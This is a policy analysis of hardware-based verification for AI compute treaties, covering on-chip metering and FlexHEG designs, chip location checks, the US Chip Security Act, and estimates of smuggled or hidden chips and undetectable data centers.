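The H100 already has counters that track its arithmetic operations and memory use. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) compares three ways to build a trustworthy meter. Adapting the existing counters would be the cheapest option but also the easiest for an operator to defeat, because the counters were designed for debugging and are accessible through firmware.

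*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a second design, with thousands of small security blocks spread across the chip. Each block has an allowance of computation that shrinks as the chip works. When the allowance runs out, the block disables some of the chip's essential logic until it receives a new signed license. The chip has to stop by default because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to chips in a shielded building with no internet connection.

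Each block would need up to 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion. Ansari suspects that each block would need more, because smartcards and payment terminals need a lot of extra circuitry to resist attackers who measure their power use or disturb their voltage.

An allowance limits how much a chip computes but not what it computes. At 40% utilization, an H100 would use up an allowance of 10²¹ FLOP in about 29 days. If a regulator gave that much to each of 100,000 chips, the operator could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in total and use it all on one very large model or divide it among 1,000 small ones. A meter on a single chip couldn't show which. To enforce a cap on the size of each training run, the regulator would need meters that exchange data.

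The third design, which Petrie and colleagues call a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (FlexHEG), does this. It adds a "guarantee processor" between the AI chip and the outside world, where it can read the data and instructions that pass in either direction. A tamper-proof enclosure surrounds both. If someone breaks into the enclosure, a detection system erases the secret keys so that the intruder can't use the chip to sign false claims, and could also blow microscopic fuses to disable the chip permanently.

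The guarantee processors in a cluster would send each other authenticated messages and combine their records into a single claim, such as "this model was trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP", without revealing the exact figure. They could also support the claim that no model above that threshold had ever been trained on those chips. To keep the rules up to date, the system could require a signed firmware update every three months and block any chip that didn't receive one.

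FlexHEG could be used for verification only, or it could also enforce rules. With enforcement, chips would block forbidden work, and a group of states would have to approve changes to the rules. Petrie and colleagues point out that the verification-only version would give states no coercive power they didn't already have. In either version, the guarantee processor couldn't detect the purpose of a computation, such as whether a user searching for security flaws plans to fix them or exploit them.

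### Why a rival state may not believe the chip

When the US lifted its export restrictions on Nvidia's H20 chip, China's internet regulator summoned the company to explain whether the chip had back doors, according to PC Gamer. Nvidia said it did not. In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, the company also rejected proposals to add remote controls, writing that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". A mandatory off-switch would therefore face opposition from both the largest AI chipmaker and the countries that buy its chips.

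The two sides of an agreement would have different reasons for distrust. Chinese inspectors who received signed reports from Nvidia chips in Texas would worry that the US government had obtained Nvidia's keys or made the company sign firmware that produces false reports. American inspectors might trust Nvidia but would worry that a Chinese operator had tampered with the chips it held. If the chips came from Huawei, the worries would be reversed.

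Tampering is a realistic concern. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes an attack in which someone replaces a chip's firmware, then disturbs the chip's voltage just as it checks the firmware's signature. A chip without protection against this may accept the false firmware. Intel's experience is also discouraging, since researchers repeatedly broke SGX, its system for isolating programs on ordinary processors, with attacks such as Foreshadow and Plundervolt.

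Ansari argues that verification can tolerate some attacks of this kind. A state laboratory can open a chip and edit its circuits with an ion beam, but doing this to thousands of chips would be impractical. A back door added during design or manufacture is a greater danger, because it would be in every chip of a production run. Ansari therefore recommends aiming for hardware on which tampering leaves evidence that inspectors can find later, rather than unbreakable hardware. This resembles the IAEA's use of seals and is a form of adequate verification.

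Petrie and colleagues would deal with hidden back doors by publishing the designs and letting all parties monitor production. Inspectors could also take sample chips apart to check that they match the published design. A few samples would be enough if every chip had the same flaw, but inspectors would have to recognize it among billions of transistors. Baker and colleagues list automatically comparing a scanned chip with its design code as an open research problem. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers another option, in which rivals develop a new design together, but they would then need time for negotiation as well as engineering.

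### Which mechanisms are ready

Ansari's paper, dated April 7, 2026, rates 20 mechanisms for governing AI through hardware, from customs data to off-switches. It uses a four-point scale adapted from technology readiness levels, which run from 1 for a bare concept to 9 for a proven system.

| Rating | Readiness level | Meaning | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | 7–9 | Working prototypes or products exist | Cloud billing records, power monitoring, physical inspection, export controls |
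| Near-term | 4–6 | Needs engineering but no basic research | Chip registries, location checks by software, attestation with commercial chips |
| Requires R&D | 2–3 | Plausible, but no working prototype | On-chip counting of operations, FlexHEG, off-switches, attestation that resists a hostile state |
| Speculative | 1 | Concept with no clear way to build it | Training runs that start only when several states have signed |

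Some mechanisms get more than one rating because an easy version is much closer to readiness than a secure one. For example, software that detects AI training from a cluster's activity is rated deployable if the operator cooperates, but only near-term if the operator tries to fool it.

None of the mechanisms that Ansari considers fully deployable today is part of a chip. The mechanisms that would be most useful for verifying a treaty mostly still need research. Ansari calls this a structural mismatch, and it suggests that a treaty signed now would have to begin with inspectors, records and outside sensors.

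The ratings come from a review of research published between 2022 and 2026, not from tests. Ansari merged overlapping proposals, rated each by its most advanced publicly documented version, and chose the more cautious rating when sources disagreed. This method can miss secret work and recent products. Workload attestation was rated low partly because Confidential Computing didn't support many chips at once, and Nvidia's Rubin racks have since removed part of that obstacle. The racks don't solve physical attacks, so attestation that could withstand a hostile state still belongs in the research category.

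### How long each kind of change takes

The deeper a change goes into the hardware, the longer it takes. An informal 2026 estimate, drawing on conversations with semiconductor companies, gives rough times for each level.

| Level of change | Time to make it | Can it cover existing chips? |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware or software | A few weeks at best, realistically one to two months | Yes, if the manufacturer signs the firmware |
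| Circuit board | A few months to add a small controller; longer to change the memory | Sometimes, by adding or replacing a component |
| Chip die (the silicon itself) | More than two years | No |

Petrie and Aarne agree with this order. As an example of a firmware change, they suggest that existing chips could require occasional authorization from a regulator, who would renew it only after auditors confirmed that the operator was following the rules. The programming might take only a month or two, but adversarial testing and negotiation would take longer. The operator might refuse to install the update, so inspectors would have to check the firmware version on every chip.

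Changing the circuit board instead of the chip is a compromise. An added controller could hash the model parameters on their way to the chip, and Petrie and Aarne suggest replacing the network card with one that performs the guarantee processor's functions. Outside companies might be able to build such a card without much help from Nvidia. But an attacker can separate two components on a board more easily than two parts of one chip, so the board would need a secure enclosure.

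Published estimates for the die vary widely but support the figure of more than two years. Petrie and Aarne estimate that changing all the leading chip designs would take one to four years, and cite reports that Nvidia's major redesigns take about three years from design to rollout. Ansari cites an earlier estimate of 18 months to four years of development. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates three to five years for FlexHEG functions on the chip itself. The first two estimates aren't fully independent, because Aarne worked on both.

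Nvidia plans to release Feynman, the generation after Rubin, in 2028. According to the informal estimate, Feynman would be the earliest generation to include verification hardware on the die, and only if engineers already knew what to build and Nvidia accepted the change immediately. The estimate was optimistic even when it was made. If work began in December 2026 and took more than two years, the first chips would arrive in 2029, too late for a 2028 launch. Developers might then need another year to train the first models on them, as they did with Blackwell.

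### Why old chips remain a problem

Releasing a secure chip doesn't make the existing ones secure. The installed base, meaning all AI chips already in use, contains only old chips on the day the first new one ships. If the total stock of computing power keeps doubling every *d* months and nobody retires any chips, the share that is new after *t* months is

new share = 1 − 2^(−*t*/*d*)

Suppose the stock of AI chips starts at 20 million H100-equivalents and doubles every 12 months. After two years it reaches 80 million. The 60 million added since the start make up 75% of the total, but the original 20 million are all still running and provide as much computing power as before.

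The real stock has been growing faster than this. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that it tripled in 2025, to about 20 million H100-equivalents sold. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimated that computing capacity was growing 2.6-fold a year, or doubling every 8.7 months. Ignoring retired chips makes little difference, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, because recent shipments are much larger than earlier ones.

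| Growth per year | Doubling time | New share after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4-fold | 24 months | 29% | 50% | 65% |
| 2-fold | 12 months | 50% | 75% | 88% |
| 2.6-fold | 8.7 months | 62% | 85% | 94% |
| 3-fold | 7.6 months | 67% | 89% | 96% |

These percentages assume that every chip sold after the starting date has the new mechanism, but factories keep making old designs after a new one appears. Nvidia had begun shipping Rubin chips by October 2026, but it had recorded no Rubin sales by the end of its July quarter, according to Epoch AI. Nvidia supplies a little over 60% of the world's AI computing power, so Google, Amazon, Huawei and others would have to add the mechanism too.

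An Epoch AI investigation suggests that old chips would stop being useful for frontier development 2.7 to 3.9 years after a new generation launches. Petrie and Aarne add their own rough estimate of the design time and get a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years from the day manufacturers start work. If manufacturers started in January 2027, the transition would end between late 2030 and late 2034. Ansari's figures, which add four years of deployment to the development time, would put the end between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

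How long old chips matter depends on the limit. If the limit is meant to stop anyone from pulling ahead of the frontier, old chips become less of a threat as the largest training runs grow. But if it bans all training above a fixed size, such as 10²⁶ FLOP, an old chip is as useful to a cheat in 2032 as in 2027, and more useful if algorithms improve.

The later secure chips arrive, the more chips without these mechanisms will already exist. If the stock of AI chips grew 2.6-fold a year from the end of 2025, it would reach about 350 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2028, just before the first secure chips might appear. At 40% utilization, 1% of those chips could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in less than a day. Growth may well slow before then, but the share of secure chips would then also rise more slowly. If an agreement itself reduced chip purchases so that the stock doubled only every two years,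 secure chips would make up half of the stock after two years instead of 85%.

A limit that relies on new chips therefore needs a way to deal with the old ones. The parties could register them and keep them out of large clusters, add external monitoring equipment, as Cankaya proposes, or switch them off. Governments could require the mechanism in all new chips well before they agree on a limit, so that fewer insecure chips are in use when the limit takes effect. But they would have to choose the design before they knew exactly what it would need to verify, which is the main argument for making it flexible.

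## Chip location checks and the US bills that would require them

Location verification confirms, by technical or physical means, that a chip is in the country or at the site where it is supposed to be. It needs much less from the hardware than recording what a chip computes, and some chips already in data centers can do it. American lawmakers want it mainly to stop smugglers from taking advanced chips to China, but treaty inspectors could use the same method to detect when declared chips have left the country.

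### How a delay limits distance

The most discussed method relies on "landmark servers", trusted computers at known locations. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains the procedure with help from Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank. A server sends the chip a challenge, and the chip signs its reply with a private key that proves its identity. The server measures how long the exchange takes. Including a new random number in each challenge prevents anyone from preparing the reply in advance.

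Light covers about 200 kilometers of optical fiber per millisecond, and the signal has to travel both ways, so

maximum distance = 200 km × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

A 10-millisecond round trip puts the chip within about 1,000 km of the server, assuming the signal travels at about 200 km per millisecond. A cheat can delay the reply, which makes the chip seem farther away, but can't make the signal travel faster than light. Radio signals travel through air at nearly 300 km per millisecond, so a cautious inspector who suspected a special radio link would raise the limit to 1,500 km.

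Suppose a chip is meant to be in southern Malaysia, and a landmark server stands in Singapore. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds by fiber or 17 by radio. A reply within 10 milliseconds therefore rules Shenzhen out. The same reply to a server in Hanoi would prove little, because Hanoi is less than 200 km from the Chinese border. A reply would have to reach Hanoi within about one millisecond to rule out China.

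Even without tampering, delays often make a chip look farther away than it is. If 800 km of winding cable connects a server to a chip 500 km away, the signal spends 8 milliseconds in the fiber on the round trip. Routers and signing the reply might add another 2 milliseconds, and a 10-millisecond total would show only that the chip is within 1,000 km. Landmark servers therefore need to be fairly close to the data centers they check. IAPS estimates that 100 to 500 of them would be needed worldwide at about $25,000 each a year, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. A demonstration with Nvidia's H100 chips used rented Google servers, so some of that equipment may already exist.

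Satellite navigation would be a poor substitute because its signals are too weak to get through a data center's walls and are easy to fake.

### What a chip's location leaves unknown

Each server can place the chip within a circle around itself, so using several servers narrows the area to where all the circles overlap. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University puts the best achievable accuracy at about 20 miles (32 km), according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). The check can therefore establish the country or region but can't reliably distinguish neighboring data centers. An operator could move chips from a declared building to a secret one across town and still pass.

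A location check also doesn't reveal what a chip is computing or for whom. A Chinese company can rent chips in Malaysia over the internet, and the check will correctly place those chips in Malaysia. The US Department of Commerce has tried to close this gap with new rules on remote access. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the rules particularly affect businesses in Malaysia and Singapore. To enforce them, officials need to know who the customers are, which they can't learn by measuring delay.

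It is also hard to tell why a chip has stopped responding to location checks. A smuggler can disconnect a chip from the servers that run the checks, but chips also go offline for repairs or because of network faults. If 1% of 100,000 tracked chips were offline for those reasons on a given day, 1,000 legitimately held chips would fail to respond, and another 500 that had left the country would hardly stand out. Chips that don't respond for weeks are more suspicious, but by then they could be running somewhere else, so someone has to check in person whether they are still where they should be.

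A capable attacker might also fake the reply. If a laboratory extracted a chip's private key, it could load the key into a small device at the permitted site and move the chip elsewhere. As with other physical attacks on chips, doing this thousands of times would be impractical, unless a software flaw exposed the keys of a whole generation of chips. Voltgrid News reports that well-resourced adversaries could make a chip appear to be somewhere it isn't, which matters more for a treaty between states than for catching ordinary smugglers.

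### From 180 days to a year

Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and Representative Bill Huizenga introduced a companion bill in the House. The original text of Huizenga's bill gave the Commerce Department 180 days after enactment to require location verification on advanced AI chips before export. Exporters would also have had to report credible information that a chip had moved, changed hands or been tampered with.

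The same text would also have required Commerce to study, within a year, protections beyond location checks, including "workload verification methods" and ways to change how illicitly acquired chips function. Commerce would then have had up to two years to mandate the ones it considered appropriate. A law aimed at smugglers could thus have led to some of the on-chip mechanisms that a treaty would need.

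On March 26, 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version of the Chip Security Act. The vote was 42–0, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*. In the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), its chairman, Brian Mast, presented the bill as part of "winning the AI Arms Race". The revision doubled the deadline to one year, qualified the requirement with "to the maximum extent practicable", and let Commerce choose among periodic audits at the customer's site, certifications, location pings and other methods.

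In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, the blogger Laiba Rehman (2026) criticizes both changes. Rehman points out that "periodic" audits need not be random or at short notice, so a customer might have time to rearrange the evidence. Rehman has no legal training, but the objection is sound, because a buyer who knew the audit date could bring chips back for the day or borrow some. Commerce could fix this by writing surprise visits into its rules. Rehman also suspects that industry pressure lengthened the deadlines, and urges Commerce to treat them as upper limits.

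Huizenga then tried to attach the measure to the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), dated June 28, 2026, is much more detailed than the original. It keeps the one-year deadline and the choice of methods, and would let Commerce set different requirements for different regions and companies. The table shows when each step would be due if the amendment became law unchanged on December 31, 2026.

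| Step | Time allowed | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce reports to Congress on which methods it plans to propose | 210 days | July 2027 |
| Commerce publishes proposed rules | 270 days | September 2027 |
| Final rules take effect for exported chips | 1 year | December 2027 |
| Commerce completes its first review of stronger methods | 2 years | December 2028 |
| Commerce may require those methods | 2 more years | December 2030 |

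The amendment no longer mentions workload verification by name, although the reviews could cover "any other method" of preventing unauthorized use. It also does not direct Commerce to require kill switches, location checks that need physical changes to the chip, or any security mechanism on chips inside the United States. Commerce could waive the requirements if they burdened American competitiveness too heavily and harmed national security, and if export controls had failed to deal with a large supply of foreign chips that escaped the rules.

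On December 3, 2026, Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, signaled support for a group of chip bills for the first time (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that his was the last approval negotiators needed. House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include three measures in the defense bill: the Chip Security Act, a ban of at least 18 months on selling Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China, and new restrictions on chipmaking equipment.

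Negotiators had not released the final text by December 4, though Bloomberg expected it within days. Faisal describes the chip security measure as requiring "location tracking or inventory monitoring", which suggests that the final text keeps the choice of methods. The deadlines and exemptions may differ from those in the June amendment. The measure's inclusion also isn't certain until Congress votes. In 2025, Nvidia lobbied successfully, with White House support, to remove a different chip measure from that year's defense bill.

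### Smuggling, and whether tracking is feasible

Supporters of the bill argue that existing export controls let many chips through. Transformer cites a Financial Times investigation that found $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips had secretly reached China in three months. Grunewald says smugglers typically use a shell company in a country such as Malaysia to import the chips legally, relabel them and ship them to China, and the company then disappears. Shipments range from a handful of chips to 10,000, so smuggling could be a source of hidden computing power under a treaty.

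The Washington Examiner's *Pass the Chip Security Act* describes two criminal cases from early 2026. In one, prosecutors accused three people of plotting to send China 600 restricted chips worth $170 million. At about $283,000 per chip, the price is closer to that of an eight-chip server, so the actual number of chips may have been several times higher. In the other case, the defendants allegedly put dummy servers in a warehouse and used hair dryers to remove labels and attach them elsewhere.

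The dummy servers are a good reason to prefer pings to simple audits, because they might fool an auditor who counts boxes and reads labels but couldn't sign a challenge. Audits are better for telling which building the chips are in and finding out why one has stopped responding, because an inspector is on site. The amendment would let Commerce combine the two methods but wouldn't require it to.

Nvidia has changed its account of chip smuggling. In 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". At a Senate hearing on December 3, 2026, he told Scott that he believed computers containing Nvidia chips were being smuggled (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). Huang maintained that the company had obeyed export controls. Senators from both parties also asked about Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed, a company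 in Singapore (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

The main technical objection came from the chip industry. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the proposed mechanisms "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". In July 2025 it joined other trade groups in asking Congress for a full review of technical feasibility before any legislation, and warned that the tracking rules might cost too much and still fail. Some critics of the 180-day deadline argued that major changes to a chip's architecture take two to three years.

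That last argument seems less than decisive because location checks appear to need only firmware and software, not a new chip. James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute, who also worked on the FlexHEG design, told Transformer that, according to Nvidia's documentation, the necessary key is already inside its processors. IAPS researchers estimated that the firmware update might cost less than $1 million and that the whole system could be working in as little as six months. Both estimates came from outsiders, before anyone had run such a system across many countries.

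Nvidia has since supplied better evidence. In November 2026, according to a summary by Newsroom America, MIT Technology Review reported that Nvidia had privately told Representative Bill Foster, a Democratic sponsor of the bill, that the bill's tracking requirements were technically doable. On November 30, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that specialize in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use its tracking tool, Fleet Intelligence. The tool helps customers prove the identity and location of their chips to US auditors, and already covers more than 100,000 chips.

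Fleet Intelligence estimates location from communication delays and from data that the servers report about themselves, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). This makes it hard to argue that tracking is infeasible. Its security can still fairly be called untested, since neither Foster's account nor Nvidia's announcement includes results from hostile testing.

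### The security objections

Nvidia rejected kill switches and backdoors in 2025, arguing that they would give hackers a way into the chip (Export Compliance Daily, *nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips*, 2025). The bill never required a kill switch, and Nvidia's argument has little force against delay-based checks. In these checks, a chip can sign a challenge without letting the server switch it off, read its data or learn its exact address.

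A narrower version of the objection is more persuasive. Any program that answers messages from outside could contain a flaw, and a list of where the world's most advanced chips are would interest thieves and foreign intelligence agencies. The June amendment requires Commerce to assess whether stronger methods would create new vulnerabilities. Careful design, such as keeping the program small and letting outsiders examine its code, can reduce the risk but can't eliminate it.

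The commercial objection applies even if the checks have no flaw. Foreign customers may distrust chips that report to an American company for the benefit of American auditors, however little the chips reveal. If enough of them switched to Huawei, the United States would lose both sales and its ability to track where the chips are. Transformer notes that Huawei remained far behind in quality and scale, which limits this danger for now. The danger could grow as Chinese chips improve, which is partly why the waiver was proposed.

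### What an export rule can teach about a treaty

Fleet Intelligence is the best available evidence of how quickly a verification function can spread to chips that customers already own. Nvidia introduced it in 2025, and it reached 100,000 chips by late 2026 without a legal mandate. Waiting for the next generation of chips would have taken years. But 100,000 is about 0.5% of the roughly 20 million frontier AI chips that Epoch AI counts worldwide. Nvidia also hasn't said when the new requirement starts or what happens to a neocloud that refuses.

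The tool's coverage of older chips is also uncertain. Voltgrid News reports that Nvidia supports the signed self-reports that Fleet Intelligence relies on only on its Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. The earlier demonstration on H100s suggests that Nvidia could support older chips too if it chose to.

Lawmaking has taken longer than the engineering was expected to take. If the June deadlines became law at the end of 2026 and Commerce used all the time allowed, the requirement would start 31 months after Cotton and Huizenga introduced their bills. IAPS thought the technical work might take six months. The measure had unanimous support in committee, needs to pass in only one country, and imposes no requirements on American data centers. A treaty would have to get through comparable procedures in at least two countries. However, Nvidia announced its own requirement while Congress was still negotiating,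 so the prospect of a law may speed up deployment before it passes.

An export rule is easier to verify than a treaty. Commerce wants to know whether a chip has gone to China or another forbidden destination, and an error of a few hundred kilometers often won't matter. Treaty inspectors would want to know whether the chip is still at its declared site and what it is being used for. Location checks could alert them when chips leave the country, and the registry of owners and locations that the bill would let Commerce keep could help them check declarations. But the registry would cover only exported chips, so it would leave out both the large American clusters that Chinese inspectors would most want to see and the chips that Huawei makes and sells in China.

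The export rule also avoids the problem of mutual trust. An American company makes the chips, writes the software and answers to American auditors, and foreign customers accept this because they want the product. China has no say in the arrangement and no reason to believe the results. Under a treaty, each side could run its own landmark servers near the other's data centers and measure delays with its own clock. But both sides would still depend on the chips' signing keys, which raise the same doubts as in any other signed report. If Washington had copies of Nvidia's keys, a machine in Texas could respond in place of a chip that had been moved out of the state.

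## Estimating the computing power an imperfect regime would miss

Every regime will overlook some chips, because operators never declared them or moved them after the inspectors left. The damage depends on how many chips there are, how fast they run, and how long they run before anyone notices:

missed compute = undetected chips × effective speed × time before detection

Effective speed is a chip's peak speed multiplied by its utilization. Suppose inspectors miss 10,000 H100-class chips, each with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, which run at 40% utilization for 180 days, or about 15.6 million seconds:

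10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 15,600,000 ≈ 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP

That is about an eighth of what xAI used to train Grok 4. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected that ten notable models would pass 10²⁶ FLOP by 2026 and more than 200 by 2030, so a hidden run of this size would be smaller than the largest open ones. It could still produce a strong model, since most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and often far less, according to Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish.

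Whether the hidden run would break an agreement depends on the threshold, and proposed thresholds differ a thousandfold. Koopmanschap and Barten compare four proposals to ban training above a fixed size. The strictest is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a MIRI draft by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), which sets the threshold at 10²⁴ FLOP. *Building the Pause Button* sets it at 10²⁵, and *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human* set it at 10²⁷.

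| Amount of training | Example | Time needed with 10,000 hidden H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | Ban in MIRI's draft | 3 days |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | Ban in *Building the Pause Button* | 29 days |
| 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Grok 4 | 4 years |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | Ban in *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human* | 8 years |

A regime that might miss 10,000 chips could be adequate for a ban at 10²⁷ FLOP, but it would be nearly useless for one at 10²⁴.

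### Chips produced, minus chips declared

Inspectors could estimate the number of undetected chips by subtraction:

undetected chips = chips produced − chips worn out or destroyed − chips verified at declared sites

No state has made such a declaration yet, so the best substitute is Epoch AI's record of who owns the world's chips. It leaves about 4.5 million of 20.2 million chips untraced. Chinese owners hold 1.12 million of these, and the rest belong to smaller companies elsewhere or to unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that researchers could trace many of them, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. A million H100s could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in about three days.

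They treat that million as an approximate upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. The true figure could be higher, because a chip with a known buyer may have moved since the sale. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives the example of Megaspeed, the Singaporean company that US senators asked Nvidia about. Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at its sites. Nobody has proved where the other 50,000 went. They are mostly newer models, with the combined computing power of about 111,000 H100s.

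Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central figure is about 3% of the world's stock. Epoch AI used two methods. The first starts from the almost 300,000 H100-equivalents that prosecutors and journalists say left legitimate channels, then corrects for false allegations and undiscovered smuggling, which gives a median of 530,000. The second multiplies the number of sellers in China's gray market by the amount each one sells, which gives a median of 700,000.

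The first route depends heavily on the share of smuggling that is detected. If the 300,000 were all genuine and made up 80% of the total, the total would be 375,000. If they made up only 10%, it would be 3 million. Epoch AI considers both rates possible and uses a median of 25%, partly because investigators detect about that share of tax evasion.

Other estimates are similar. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) estimated that around 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024 alone, with a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI borrowed part of the CNAS method. A single case can also shift the estimates. ChinaTalk's median for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 after prosecutors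 accused people at the server maker Supermicro of diverting billions of dollars' worth of chips.

Trade records provide a separate hint of smuggling. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Smuggling could explain some of the gap, but so could differences in how the two countries record goods that pass through several ports.

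The world production total already includes smuggled chips, so adding them to the global gap would count them twice. They matter when inspectors check one country's declaration, and ChinaTalk's figures show how uncertain that check would be for China.

| Chips located in China | Central estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1.35 million |
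| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |

These add up to about 1.8 million. (ChinaTalk's full estimate of 2.8 million includes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, which other governments would declare.) Suppose China declared 1.8 million. If all three sources were at the top of their ranges, the true figure would be 3 million, and the declaration would omit 1.2 million. If all three were at the bottom, China would have fewer than 1.2 million, and its declaration would be too high. Neither extreme is likely, but an honest declaration could easily differ from the estimate by several hundred thousand.

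Domestic production is hard to estimate partly because nobody outside China has thoroughly tested how Chinese chips perform. ChinaTalk also leaves out the smallest manufacturers, which publish no specifications. Inspectors with access to factory records could narrow this range considerably. They would have more trouble estimating the number of smuggled chips, because they wouldn't have similar records from smugglers.

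Old chips cause errors in the other direction. ChinaTalk doesn't deduct chips that have failed, though China bought nearly 200,000 of Nvidia's A100s between 2020 and 2022 and some have probably failed. If 3% of the world's 20.2 million chips had failed, about 600,000 would be missing for innocent reasons, nearly as many as Epoch AI thinks smugglers took to China. A cheat could falsely claim that hidden chips had failed. The parties could prevent this by requiring operators to keep failed chips until inspectors have counted them.

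The margin of error also grows with the stock. A 1% error is about 200,000 chips today and would be more than 500,000 after another year of 2.6-fold growth.

### What a hidden data center gives away

Inspectors may be able to work out by subtraction that chips are missing, but not where they are. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, July 2026) examines which signs of a data center remain visible as it gets smaller. Cooling equipment is the most useful sign for satellites, because chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat.

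| H100-equivalents | Power | Visible signs | Can outsiders find it if nobody hides it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers on an unusually small building | Mostly |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets | With difficulty |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Fits in a 12-meter container with ordinary air conditioning | Hardly ever from outside |

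A building for 10,000 chips needs only about 2,000 square meters. Only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, so a row of cooling towers on a small building stands out. The researcher Joshua Clymer tested a program for finding data centers in satellite images. It found every data center above 10 megawatts in the sample and missed all four below that size.

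Electricity records also become less useful as data centers get smaller. Between 335 and 1,325 data centers worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts, few enough for inspectors to check one by one. Between 10,000 and 30,000 draw more than 0.1 megawatts, but millions of ordinary businesses also draw about 0.1 megawatts. Even large AI clusters can be confused with cryptocurrency mines, whose steady power use is similar. The US government has identified 137 of these mines, some drawing up to 500 megawatts.

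Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the 10,000-chip figure comes from a single analysis of public images. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. But a state actively hiding a data center would be harder to catch, and Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody could completely rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips. They still think 100,000 would be difficult to conceal.

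Sites of these sizes are a serious problem for the strictest thresholds. A thousand H100s, which satellites would probably miss, could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in 29 days. The same site would need about 80 years to reach a ban threshold of 10²⁷ FLOP.

### Better algorithms and scattered chips

Two trends make a given number of missed chips more dangerous over time. The first is algorithmic progress. If it halves the computation needed for the same model every year, as in the earlier illustration, a project that needs 10,000 chips today would need 2,500 in two years and about 1,000 in a little over three. The project would then fit in a building that looks like a supermarket from above. Lowering the legal threshold would keep the rule up to date but wouldn't make the building easier to find.

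The second trend is distributed training, in which developers spread one training run over many sites. Internet links between sites are much slower than the connections inside a data center, but researchers are finding ways to train with less communication. The remaining delays reduce utilization in the formula. If 10,000 scattered chips achieved 20% utilization instead of 40%, they would perform about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 180 days, half as much as in one building but still three times the limit in *Building the Pause Button*.

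MIRI's draft agreement would require states to register any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) describes a simulation showing that a violator could, in principle, evade this rule by combining thousands of small groups of chips, each below the registration limit. MIRI responded by adding a limit on each cluster's total memory. According to the simulation, this would nearly double the cost of a frontier-scale training run and force the violator to use five times as many sites.

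More sites mean more chances of discovery. Suppose each site has a one-in-10,000 chance of being found in a given month, independently of the others. The chance that inspectors find at least one that month is 18% with 2,000 sites and 63% with 10,000. MIRI expects that a secret network would need tens of thousands of sites and that technicians would have to visit all of them, and it considers it highly unlikely that such an operation would stay secret. But finding one site might not expose the rest, since its operator could deny any connection. The simulation extrapolates from published experiments to larger scales than anyone has tried.

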